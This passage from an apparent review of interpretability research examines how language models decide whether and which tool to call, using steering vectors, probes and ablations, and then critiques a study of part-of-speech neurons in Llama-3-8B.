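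Here $z$ is the average logit and $\mu$ is the tool-call vector. A value of 1 means the vector accounts for the whole gap, so both interventions slightly overshoot.

Patching the whole activation also works, so the vector is unlikely to be an interpretability illusion. But the term "necessity" overstates what the second measure shows. Subtracting the vector removes a signal for calling and also pushes the activation to where it would be on an analysis prompt. That push could stop a call even if the model had other ways to make one.

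### Other tools, long conversations and requests without a verb

To see whether a vector built from programming prompts also works on other prompts, Gong and colleagues tested it on web searches, database queries and sending emails, and on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The τ²-Bench prompts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. They also tried requests with no action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". The table shows how often the intervention reversed the model's decision, and how often a random vector of the same length did.

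| Setting | Intervention | Tool-call vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, database and email requests | Add | 100% | 0% |
| Web, database and email requests | Subtract | 100% | 0% |
| τ²-Bench | Add | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| τ²-Bench | Subtract | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| No action verb | Subtract | 93.1% | Not tested |
| No action verb | Subtract 1.5 times the vector | 100% | 16.2% |

The first two rows are the easiest test, because the prompts kept the original scaffold and the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each kind of task. The τ²-Bench results are more impressive because the researchers used the vector unchanged in conversations that looked nothing like the original prompts. When they subtracted the vector, though, the model still made its call in nearly two-thirds of cases. The vector affects decisions in these conversations, but controls them less completely than in the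 paired prompts.

### A default to call

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold already creates a tendency to call the tool, which analysis verbs suppress and execution verbs such as "write" mostly leave unchanged.

The researchers removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability that the model's first token would be the marker. The neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process".

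| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool schema | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Without the format template | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

With only the format template, the model almost always calls a tool, whatever verb the request uses. Its decision depends on the request mainly when the prompt also describes the tool. Part of that effect comes from the length of the description, because unrelated text of the same length had a similar but weaker effect. As expected, calls disappear without the template, because the instruction to use the marker is in the template.

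The strength of the default depends on what counts as a neutral prompt. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the model called the tool 86.7% of the time with a neutral verb, but only 32.3% of the time when the prompt gave the task without a verb. The neutral verb "handle" might suggest doing something. Compared with no verb, execution verbs raise the call rate to 100% and analysis verbs lower it to zero. The model made no calls in response to greetings or unrelated questions, so the default applies only when there is a task.

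### How analysis verbs suppress the call

The gap between execution and analysis prompts along the tool-call vector is close to zero for the first fifteen layers and grows fastest in layers 20 to 23. In those four layers, MLP blocks supply 77.7% of what the components write along the vector, and attention heads supply the rest. The MLP block in layer 23 alone contributes 22.5, compared with a total gap of about 60 at layer 24.

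Gong and colleagues used transcoders to see what these blocks respond to. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, expressing the output as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A feature can widen the gap by promoting a call on execution prompts or by suppressing one on analysis prompts. Over the four layers, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much in total as those more active on execution prompts, although execution features dominated in layer 20. One of the suppressing features in layer 23 is most active on prompts with "discuss" and "explore", and it promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

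To test whether these features suppress calls, the researchers set five of the strongest to zero, out of 655,360 in the four layers. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when they removed random features from the same layers. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls, but they are only part of the mechanism. Removing them closed just 9% of the gap, and most prompts still got a text reply. The transcoders also seem to miss a good deal. In layer 23, the contributions of all the features add up to 7.4 even when their signs are ignored, which is only a third of what the MLP block writes if the two measurements are on the same scale.

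Another experiment showed that, on the prompts tested, the MLP blocks affect the decision through the tool-call vector. When the researchers swapped the outputs of all four blocks between the two prompts in each pair, the model called a tool on 95.0% of analysis prompts. They then restored only the original amount of activity along the vector's direction at layer 24, and the call rate fell to zero.

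The reverse swap had surprisingly little effect. Execution prompts that received the analysis prompts' MLP outputs lost about three-quarters of the gap, yet the model still called a tool on 93.0% of them. The threshold for calling therefore seems to be much closer to the typical analysis prompt than to the typical execution prompt, as we would expect if calling is the default. Near the threshold, the rest of the activation also matters. When the researchers restored everything except the activity along the vector, the call rate on execution prompts dropped to 58.0%, even though that activity was the same as before.

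### From the vector to the first token

After layer 24, three attention heads (L29H9, L33H11 and L33H29) help turn the model's state into a token. They attend more to the format template on execution prompts than on analysis prompts, and add more to the marker's logit. When Gong and colleagues added the tool-call vector to analysis prompts, the contribution of L33H29 rose from 11.1 to 24.4, almost exactly its level on execution prompts. The other two heads showed the same pattern.

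These heads respond to the vector, but none of them determines the decision. Replacing the output of L33H29 on analysis prompts with its output on execution prompts changed the decision in only 4.9% of cases, and doing the same for L33H11 never changed it. The same replacement changed it in 36.9% of cases for L25H6, an earlier head that presumably acts through later components. Ranking heads by their direct contribution to the marker's logit would miss L25H6, because it adds almost nothing directly.

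Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 34 raised the call rate from 3.6% to 53.3%, the largest effect of any MLP block. Much of this effect may come from a single transcoder feature that is active at the boundaries of tool schemas. On another set of test prompts, restoring that feature alone gave a call rate of 37.0%, close to the 41.0% for the whole block, while a control feature gave 6.5%.

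### Seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the main experiments on six more models and built a new vector for each. Layer numbers start from zero, and each intervention acts on the layer's input.

| Model | Layer | Suff | Nec | τ²-Bench calls suppressed | τ²-Bench calls induced | Calls suppressed, no action verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
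| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

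In all seven models, the features more active on analysis prompts made the larger contribution, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. This is the best evidence that suppression isn't limited to Qwen3-8B.

The evidence for a compact decision state is weaker for the two Qwen3.5 models. In both, the intervention comes just before the last layer, where almost any change to the activation affects the output almost directly. Subtracting 1.5 times a random vector also stopped 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls on requests without an action verb, so its 100% in the last column is weaker evidence than it seems. The vector for Qwen3.5-4B came from τ²-Bench conversations, so its τ²-Bench results don't test transfer from programming.

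### One control point, a thousand components

Although the tool-call vector is a single direction at one layer and one position, the decision to call a tool may not come from a small set of components. Gong and colleagues used two automated methods to look for a small set that produces the decision, and their results suggest that there isn't one.

The first method discards connections between components if removing them has little effect. In Qwen3-8B it left a core of 18 components. Copying the core's outputs from the execution run into the analysis run restored essentially all of the difference in the decision score. But random sets of 18 components restored 97.7% of it on average, so this is little evidence that the core is special. Replacing the core's outputs in the execution run with those from the analysis run lowered the score by about 60% of the difference, which suggests that the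 core matters but that other components still account for a good part of the difference.

The second method ranks the connections by importance and keeps only the top ones, holding all others at their values from the analysis run.

| Connections kept | Components involved | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 229 | −1% |
| 10,000 | 553 | 28% |
| 50,000 | 937 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 81% |

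A set of 2,000 connections already includes all 18 core components but recovers nothing. Even 100,000 connections, involving most of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, recover only 81%. The methods probably disagree because the first lets the rest of the network respond normally to the copied outputs, while the second blocks every connection outside the selected set.

The compact vector and the distributed circuit are compatible because the residual stream is a sum. Many components contribute to the state at the last position, and many later components use it. A researcher who changes the sum can change the decision without knowing how the model produced that sum. The decision is therefore localised to a layer, a position and a direction, but not to a component. The vector is a control handle in Joshi and colleagues' sense, but the details of how the model gets from the prompt to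 the state at the last position remain unknown.

### When the model reasons first

The experiments above used models that respond without writing out reasoning. When a model reasons first, it could decide while reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks tested. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case where the model calls a tool above a random case where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

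Steering with a difference-of-means vector, computed from activations before the reasoning began, changed many decisions about whether to call a tool. For Qwen3-4B on one benchmark, steering at the highest strength induced tool calls in 62% of cases and suppressed them in 49%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision. In one example, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

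Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice before they start to reason, and that the written reasoning often rationalises that choice. The probe results support the first claim, at least as a strong tendency. The steering results are weaker evidence about timing, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. The steering results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model decides before it starts to reason.

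### Needing a tool and deciding to call one

A model can call a calculator for a sum it could easily do without one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as needing a tool for a task if it fails the task without one. Need in this sense depends on the model and the task, and is separate from the model's decision to call the tool.

A probe trained on 900 tasks predicted whether a tool was needed from the activations at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. It was also at least 0.83 within each of the three levels of task difficulty, so the probe wasn't relying only on differences between the levels. The probe used the activations of all layers together, so it doesn't show where in the model the information is.

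The models often didn't act on this information. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares whether a model needs a tool with whether it calls one. The researchers counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of 4,000 arithmetic problems but used it on 49%. Across four models, tool use did not match need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Probes could often predict both need and tool use from the activations, but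 in the late layers at the last position, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles.

Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, which may be too strong. Long sums look different from short ones, so a probe for whether the model needs a tool could be detecting the sum's length rather than any assessment the model makes of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to decode in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the problem, and their probes did less well on factual questions.

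The accuracy of such probes also depends heavily on the tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *ASA* that probes predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC above 0.99 in small Qwen2.5 models. The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) were right in about 75% of cases for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, with many false positives and false negatives.

Some evidence suggests that a direction representing the need for a tool can influence whether the model calls one. When Wang and colleagues added such a direction to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations, the probability of starting a call rose by 5.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability. But their labels came from the benchmark, not from the model's own failures, so the direction may represent requests that usually go with a tool rather than the model's own need for one. An experimenter could distinguish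 the two by changing the activity along the need direction in a model like Qwen3-8B and checking whether activity along the tool-call vector also changes.

Real decisions also have more than two outcomes. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, distinguish calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. They steered Qwen3-8B on 87 requests where it called a tool although it should have declined. The steering stopped the call in 52 cases, but the model declined in only 38 of them and made a different mistake in the other 14. Steering can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. In Phi-3.5-mini, one intervention corrected 55 more decisions than it broke across the whole test set, but it broke 52 of the 93 initially correct decisions on which it was active.

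## How a language model chooses which tool to call

In several open language models, adding a single vector to the activations at the last position of the prompt can switch the call from one tool to another. It is harder to show that the vector represents a choice of tool, because it might instead represent the topic of the request or just make another tool's name a more likely next word.

### A vector for each tool

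*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* isolates the choice of tool by ending each prompt just before the tool's name in a call. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt for two or three example requests per tool, then averaged the recordings for each tool $i$ to get its tool vector, $\bar{h}_i$. To predict the tool for a new request, they picked the tool vector closest to the request's activation by cosine similarity. To steer from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the scaled difference of means $\alpha(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$ once, before the model wrote the name. Gong and colleagues built their vector for the decision to call any tool in much the same way, but this method uses a separate steering vector for each pair of tools.

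The main test used 15 invented tools, such as `get_weather`, `translate` and `play_music`, which form 210 ordered pairs. The examples used to make the vectors did not include the test requests. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model name the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

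These rates depend a good deal on the example requests. For Gemma 3 4B, the rate was 57% when the researchers tested on the third request for each tool, as in the main experiment, but 38% when they tested on the first.

### Tools that share a first token

Four of the invented tools have names that start with the token "get": `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. An edit at the last layer can change only the next token, because no attention heads come after it to carry the change to later positions. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the researchers steer towards `get_news` at that layer, the edit promotes "get", which the model was about to write anyway. The model still completes the name as `get_weather`.

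This limits how well steering can do on the whole list. Steering can switch the model to each of the eleven tools with a unique first token from any of the 14 others, which makes 154 pairs. From each of those eleven, it can also switch the model to at most one of the "get" tools, which adds up to 11 more. Steering can therefore succeed on at most 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%, and it succeeded on 161 to 163 in the three strongest models.

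Renaming the tools confirmed this explanation. When every tool's name began with a different token, steering's success rate rose from 57% to 89% for Gemma 3 4B and from 71% to 90% for Qwen 3 4B. When the researchers named the tools `tool_00` to `tool_14`, which all start with the same token, steering switched at most 2 of the 210 pairs on each of seven models. Most of the failures on the original list therefore come from the names and are weak evidence about what the tool vectors contain.

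Scoring only the first token can count a failed switch as a success. A call to `get_weather`, for example, counts as a switch to `get_news` because both names start with `get`. The eight models score 81% to 100% under this rule. An earlier version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported a headline range of 77% to 100%, and the original software checked only the beginnings of tool names.

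### Real tools and near-synonyms

The researchers also tested real APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. They took two lists of APIs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and one from ToolBench, a large collection of web services.

| Tool list | Calls switched to the target, eight models |
|---|---|
| Invented tools | 56–78% |
| τ-bench, airline | 47–77% |
| τ-bench, retail | 10–77% |
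| ToolBench, five domains | 23–37% |

The figures for real APIs come from only 30 pairs per model and list. They are probably a little too high, because the test requests were among the examples used to build the vectors.

The ToolBench list has three APIs in each of five domains, such as finance. On three models the researchers examined closely, steering moved the call to the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs, but to the right API in only 8 to 12. A vector built from the average of each domain's tools succeeded and failed on exactly the same pairs. Steering never worked between APIs in the same domain. The researchers conclude that on this list the vector encodes the domain but not the specific API. However, the three APIs in a domain share a first token, so an edit at the last layer couldn't have separated them even if their vectors differed in a useful way. Renaming the APIs so that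 their first tokens differ would show which explanation is right.

Steering also fails to switch calls between some tools that do nearly the same thing. It never changed a call from `send_email` to `send_message` in four trials on each of three models. The researchers say this is because the two tools' vectors are almost parallel, but the shared first word may again be part of the reason. The vectors for `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`, whose first words differ, are even more alike, yet steering switched the call in two of four trials on each model.

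A larger test used MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar tools. Steering switched the chosen tool in 64% to 68% of 995 requests. On this benchmark, steering became gradually less reliable as the vectors in a pair became more similar. It worked on 67% to 84% of the least similar third of pairs and 47% to 57% of the most similar third.

### Reading a request or reading a choice

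Tool vectors can identify the right tool even in models that can barely call it. The table compares models' written output on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with the tools identified from their activations using tool vectors. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests.

| Model | Writes the right tool | Tool vectors identify the right tool |
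|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |
| Sentence encoder, request only | – | 81% |

Decoding the right tool from a model's activations doesn't show that the model has chosen it. In the last row, a sentence encoder, which is a small network that turns a sentence into a vector, identified the right tool about as often as the best of the language models' activations did. It was given only the request, without the list of tools, and couldn't have called any of them. A request about the weather differs enough from one about share prices to be matched with the right examples. This undermines the earlier version of the paper, which concluded from such results that base models already represent the right tool and that instruction tuning connects this representation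 to the output.

A better test keeps the request the same and changes the available tools. The researchers deleted the tool that each request needed, and in 35 cases across three models, the model named another tool from the list. This replacement could be identified from the activations after the deletion in 22 of the 35 cases, compared with 7 for the activations before it. Since the request hadn't changed, its topic can't explain the difference. The sample is small, but this is the clearest evidence that the activations reflect the available tools as well as the request.

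Reading the request can still help predict errors, which were more common when a request was about equally close to two tool vectors. This signal predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, though each model made only 13 to 61 errors. But when the researchers replaced a model's choice with the tool that had the closest vector in 20 multi-step airline tasks, the success rate changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models. With so few tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant.

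### Choosing a tool or promoting its name

Successful steering can be misleading too. After the last layer, a language model scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum of the final activations, with a separate set of weights for each token. Leaving aside a normalisation step, adding $\alpha d$ changes the gap between the scores of two tool names by

$$\alpha\,(w_b - w_a)\cdot d$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output weights for the first tokens of the two names. Any vector $d$ with enough activity along $w_b - w_a$ will switch the call at this point, whatever else it represents. It need not have anything to do with how the model normally chooses.

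To test this, the researchers compared the steering vector with the output direction, $w_b - w_a$, at eight layers. They also tested the steering vector after removing its component along the output direction and rescaling the rest to the original length. If steering only promotes a name, then at every layer the output direction should work at least as well as the steering vector, and the vector without that component should fail. The table gives the number of pairs switched out of 210, using the names with unique first tokens.

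| Model and layer | Steering vector | Steering vector without the output part | Output direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

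At the last layer, the output direction produces all of the steering vector's effect, as suspected, although it makes up only a small part of the vector. The headline rates of 56% to 78% come from this layer, so they are weak evidence about how a model chooses. In the middle layers, the steering vector switches far more calls than the output direction does, and its effect hardly depends on the output part. The vector must therefore act there on something that later layers turn into a tool's name.

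The researchers picked the middle layers because the difference was largest there, but the steering vector also did better at those layers in tests on other requests. The band of layers where it does better is fairly narrow. By layer 23 of Gemma 3 4B, the output direction switches more pairs than the steering vector.

The middle-layer result doesn't rule out the topic explanation. A vector from `get_weather` to `play_music` is also a vector from weather requests to music requests, and later layers might produce the matching tool call from the new topic. The researchers did switch calls between airline tools, which share a broad topic, but only at the last layer, where making a tool's name more likely is enough to change the call. The deletion experiment suggests a way to separate tool from topic. An experimenter could build the steering vector from pairs of prompts with the same request but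 different tool lists, so that it couldn't carry a change of topic, and then add it in the middle layers.

The researchers also patched the difference between two requests' activations, either in full or only along the steering vector. The full patch had a clear effect at 29 layers across five models. At those layers, patching only the part along the steering vector reproduced 30% to 84% of the effect.

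### Heads and layers

The researchers looked for the components involved by patching one attention head or MLP block at a time between two requests that need different tools. They measured how much each patch changed the score of the original tool's name, averaged over ten pairs of tools.

In Gemma 3 4B, two heads in layer 17 (L17H0 and L17H1) had the largest effects, and the strongest head had about three times the effect of the strongest MLP block. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest MLP block had nearly equal effects. The five strongest heads accounted for 22% of the total effect of all heads in Gemma but only 6% in Qwen. This is partly because Qwen has 1,152 heads and Gemma has 272, so each of Qwen's heads would have a smaller share even if the models worked alike.

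The two models' results are more alike for whole layers. Copying a layer's entire attention output at the last position closed 44% of the gap between the two names at layer 23 of Gemma and 41% at layer 24 of Qwen, both about 70% of the way through the network. Copying the MLP output there closed only 2% to 3%. This makes sense because only attention can bring information about the request to the last position. Surprisingly, copying the attention output of Gemma's layer 17, which contains the two strongest heads, closed just 11% of the gap. The head and layer experiments measure different scores, so their results need not match.

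The evidence localises the choice to a position and a range of layers in both models. A few attention heads stand out in Gemma but not in the other model, and the researchers don't claim to have found a complete circuit in either.

### Inputs for the tool

After steering switches the tool, the model often writes inputs that suit the new one. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B towards the search tool on a request for the weather in Tokyo, it searched for "weather in Tokyo". When they steered it towards `get_directions` on a request for a 7 am alarm, it asked for a route to the nearest hospital.

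The tool vector doesn't need to contain these inputs. When the researchers wrote the target tool's name into the prompt without steering, Gemma produced inputs in the right format in 70% of cases, the same as with steering. The researchers also tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the tool the same, but this failed in all 30 trials. They made that edit at the position before the tool's name, and an edit at the position where the model writes the input might work better. The results are consistent with the model choosing the tool first and working out the inputs while writing the call.

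### Links between successive calls

An agent often needs the result of one tool call as an input to another. It might look up a customer to get an ID, then use the ID to fetch an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe to detect such links in Qwen3-32B. They used 105 simulated retail conversations and counted two calls as linked if at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's inputs.

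The probe had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a classifier given only the order and number of the calls, and 0.830 for one that also used tool names and overlaps in the text. The activations therefore add some information, though less than the probe's score alone suggests. For indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, the probe scored 0.986, compared with 0.823 for call order, but Sun and Kazakov point out that the unlinked pairs in this test were easier to recognise. The probe also outperformed call order in two other benchmarks, but its advantage disappeared in one where call order is almost enough to identify the links.

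The probe seems to detect the pattern of links more than the values passed along them. Swapping an ID for another valid one hardly changed the links it found, while replacing a tool's output with an empty result changed them considerably. This contrast also held in a second benchmark where the later calls stayed the same. But part of the contrast could arise because an empty result changes the text more than a new ID does.

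There is no evidence yet that the model uses this information to act. Patching the activations at an earlier call slightly shifted the probe's output at a later one, but never changed the call the model made. The probe also reads the activations at the end of each call, when the model has already written both calls, so it detects a link that already exists in the conversation rather than a plan to make one.

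### Rhyme words prepared in advance

A tool vector acts just before the name it promotes, so it can't show whether a language model prepares an output several words ahead, as the Sokoban network does with its moves. The best-known evidence of such planning comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, and suppressing them led it towards "habit" instead. When the researchers added features for a word of their choice in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but other tests find it mainly in larger models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had rhyme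 information clearly concentrated at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering could change the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but that the models didn't choose the preceding words to lead up to it. In the small models tested in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but intervening with the same directions just before the rhyme word changed it. Those models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's.

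## Verbs in language models

Research on language models has looked more for representations of verbs, which are a grammatical class of words, than for representations of actions, which are things that somebody does. The most direct study, on Llama-3-8B, found that disabling about 1% of the neurons in its MLP blocks often changes the grammatical class of the word the model predicts next. The study didn't show that any of those neurons are specific to verbs, and it didn't test whether they relate to actions.

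### Verbs without actions, actions without verbs

Many verbs describe actions, but some don't, and nouns can describe actions too.

| | Describes an action | Doesn't describe an action |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "She kicked the ball" | "She knew the answer" |
| Noun | "a kick", "the destruction of the city" | "a table", "the answer" |

Linguists call phrases like "John's destruction of the city" action nominal constructions. *From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) explains that such a phrase can keep the participants of "John destroyed the city" while appearing where a sentence usually has a noun.

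The line between actions and states is partly a matter of convention. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) describes an annotation scheme that labels "the cat thinks about jazz", "the cat hangs on the windowsill" and "the cat is working on catching mice" as states. A researcher looking for action neurons could reasonably classify "think" or "work" as actions.

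A neuron that represents actions and a neuron that represents verbs should both respond to "destroy", but only the first should respond to "destruction" and only the second to "know". Comparing ordinary verbs with ordinary nouns doesn't distinguish the two neurons, because most of the verbs will describe actions and most of the nouns won't. An action verb in a prompt also doesn't determine what the model itself will do, as the different effects of "write" and "discuss" on Qwen3-8B showed.

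### The search for verb neurons in Llama-3-8B

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons that help Llama-3-8B predict a verb, noun, adjective or adverb as the next word. They cut off sentences from the British National Corpus partway through and had another language model complete each fragment ten times. They kept a fragment only if the next word was the same part of speech in the original sentence and in all ten completions. The final set had 2,000 fragments followed by a noun, 2,000 by a verb, 500 by an adjective and 300 by an adverb. They used half of these to find neurons and the other half to train and test classifiers.

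This strict selection gives clean labels, but it favours fragments whose grammar nearly determines the next word's part of speech. "She wanted to" almost has to continue with a verb, though many verbs would fit. A neuron that matters for such fragments might respond to the word "to" rather than represent any verb.

To measure how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. They scaled the neuron's activation up from zero to its normal value in ten steps. At each step they measured the slope, which is how fast the probability of the predicted word class rises with the activation. The neuron's attribution is its normal activation times the average slope:

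$$A_i = \bar{f}_i \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial P^{C}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{10}\bar{f}_i\right)}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the normal activation of neuron $i$, and $P^C$ is the probability that the next word belongs to class $C$, the class of the word the model predicts. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.05 has an attribution of 0.1, so it accounts for about 10 percentage points of $P^C$.

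The researchers then narrowed the set of neurons in three steps. For each fragment, they took the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest attributions (about 700 of 14,336). For each word class, they kept the 100 neurons per layer that were in this top 5% most often. Finally, they used a chi-squared test to discard neurons that showed no significant preference among the four classes. This left 5,228 neurons across all 32 layers, or 1.1% of the total.

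### How specialised the neurons are

The neurons are spread over all 32 layers mostly because the researchers chose candidates separately in every layer. Only the number that passed the final test could vary much between layers, ranging from 84 in layer 31 to 231 in layer 24. The total also depends on their settings. When they kept 200 neurons per class instead of 100, 478 neurons passed in layer 24.

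Many candidates matter for more than one word class. In layer 20, the four lists of 100 contain only 209 different neurons, so each neuron is on nearly two lists on average, though some are on only one.

The chi-squared test also sets a low bar for a preference. Suppose a neuron is in the top 5% for 55% of the fragments that lead to verbs, 45% of those that lead to nouns, and half of the rest. With 1,000 verbs, 1,000 nouns, 250 adjectives and 150 adverbs, it would appear 550, 450, 125 and 75 times. Without any preference, we would expect 500, 500, 125 and 75. The test statistic is

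$$\chi^2 = \frac{(550-500)^2}{500} + \frac{(450-500)^2}{500} + 0 + 0 = 10$$

This is above 7.81, the 5% significance threshold for four classes, so the neuron would pass even though it matters for nouns almost as often as for verbs.

Sajjad and colleagues point out in their survey that attribution has a more general limit. It identifies the neurons that matter for a prediction, but not the concept those neurons have learned.

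### A classifier that is given part of the answer

Saki Norouzi and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons can be used to predict the class of the next word. They computed attributions for the second half of the fragments and recorded which of the selected neurons were in the top 5% each time. They then trained a classifier for each layer to predict the word class from this record. Accuracy averaged 73% in the first five layers and 92% in the last five. In the last layer, 97 neurons were enough for 91% accuracy. Always guessing "verb" would be correct about 42% of the time.

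These figures are weak evidence that the activations encode the word class, because the researchers used the class to compute the attributions. Suppose that two neurons always have an activation of 1, and that neuron A promotes verbs while neuron B promotes nouns. The researchers compute attributions for the class the model predicts, so A scores highly when the model predicts a verb and B scores highly when it predicts a noun. A classifier could then identify the class perfectly from the attributions, although neither activation changes.

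The leak could also explain why accuracy rises with depth. Neurons in late layers affect the output more directly, so their attributions should depend more on which class the researchers chose to measure. We would also expect Llama to encode the class of the next word by the last layer, since it is about to produce that word. The researchers could have avoided the leak by training the classifier on the activations themselves, or by computing attributions for the same class on every fragment.

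In 31 of the 32 layers, the classifiers' reported accuracy is the same to two decimal places before and after the chi-squared test removed neurons, even in the last layer, where the test removed 105 of 202. In the exception, layer 5, one classifier's scores after the test are identical to those for layer 4. These matches look like an error in the table, although the test may simply have removed neurons that didn't help the classifiers.

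### Disabling the neurons

The ablation is better evidence than the classifiers, because it tests whether the model uses the neurons. The researchers disabled all 5,228 of them and counted how often the predicted word changed class, using 200 fragments for each class. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Class of the original prediction | Changed after disabling the selected neurons | Changed after disabling random neurons |
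|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly matter much more than random ones. But the researchers disabled the neurons for all four classes together, so the figure of 46.3% doesn't measure the effect of disabling verb neurons alone. They don't report that experiment, so the study doesn't show whether disabling only the verb neurons would spare nouns. The lower figure for nouns doesn't help to answer this, because a damaged model might fall back on nouns, which are common, or it might have more neurons that can make up for the loss for nouns.

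The random neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons contribute little to any given prediction, whereas the researchers selected the 5,228 neurons for contributing often. A fairer comparison would use the roughly 1,400 neurons that appeared in the lists of 100 but failed the chi-squared test, since these also contribute often but show no significant preference for a word class.

In a similar experiment, *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, disabled the five neurons in the Olmo model that had the highest integrated-gradients scores on prompts that call for a pronoun. Pronouns became much rarer among the model's ten most probable next words, and unrelated words such as verbs became more common. Disabling random neurons had no statistically significant effect. Removing neurons that support the expected word can therefore shift a model towards other word classes,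 but that shift alone doesn't show what the neurons represent.

### The comparison with brain lesions

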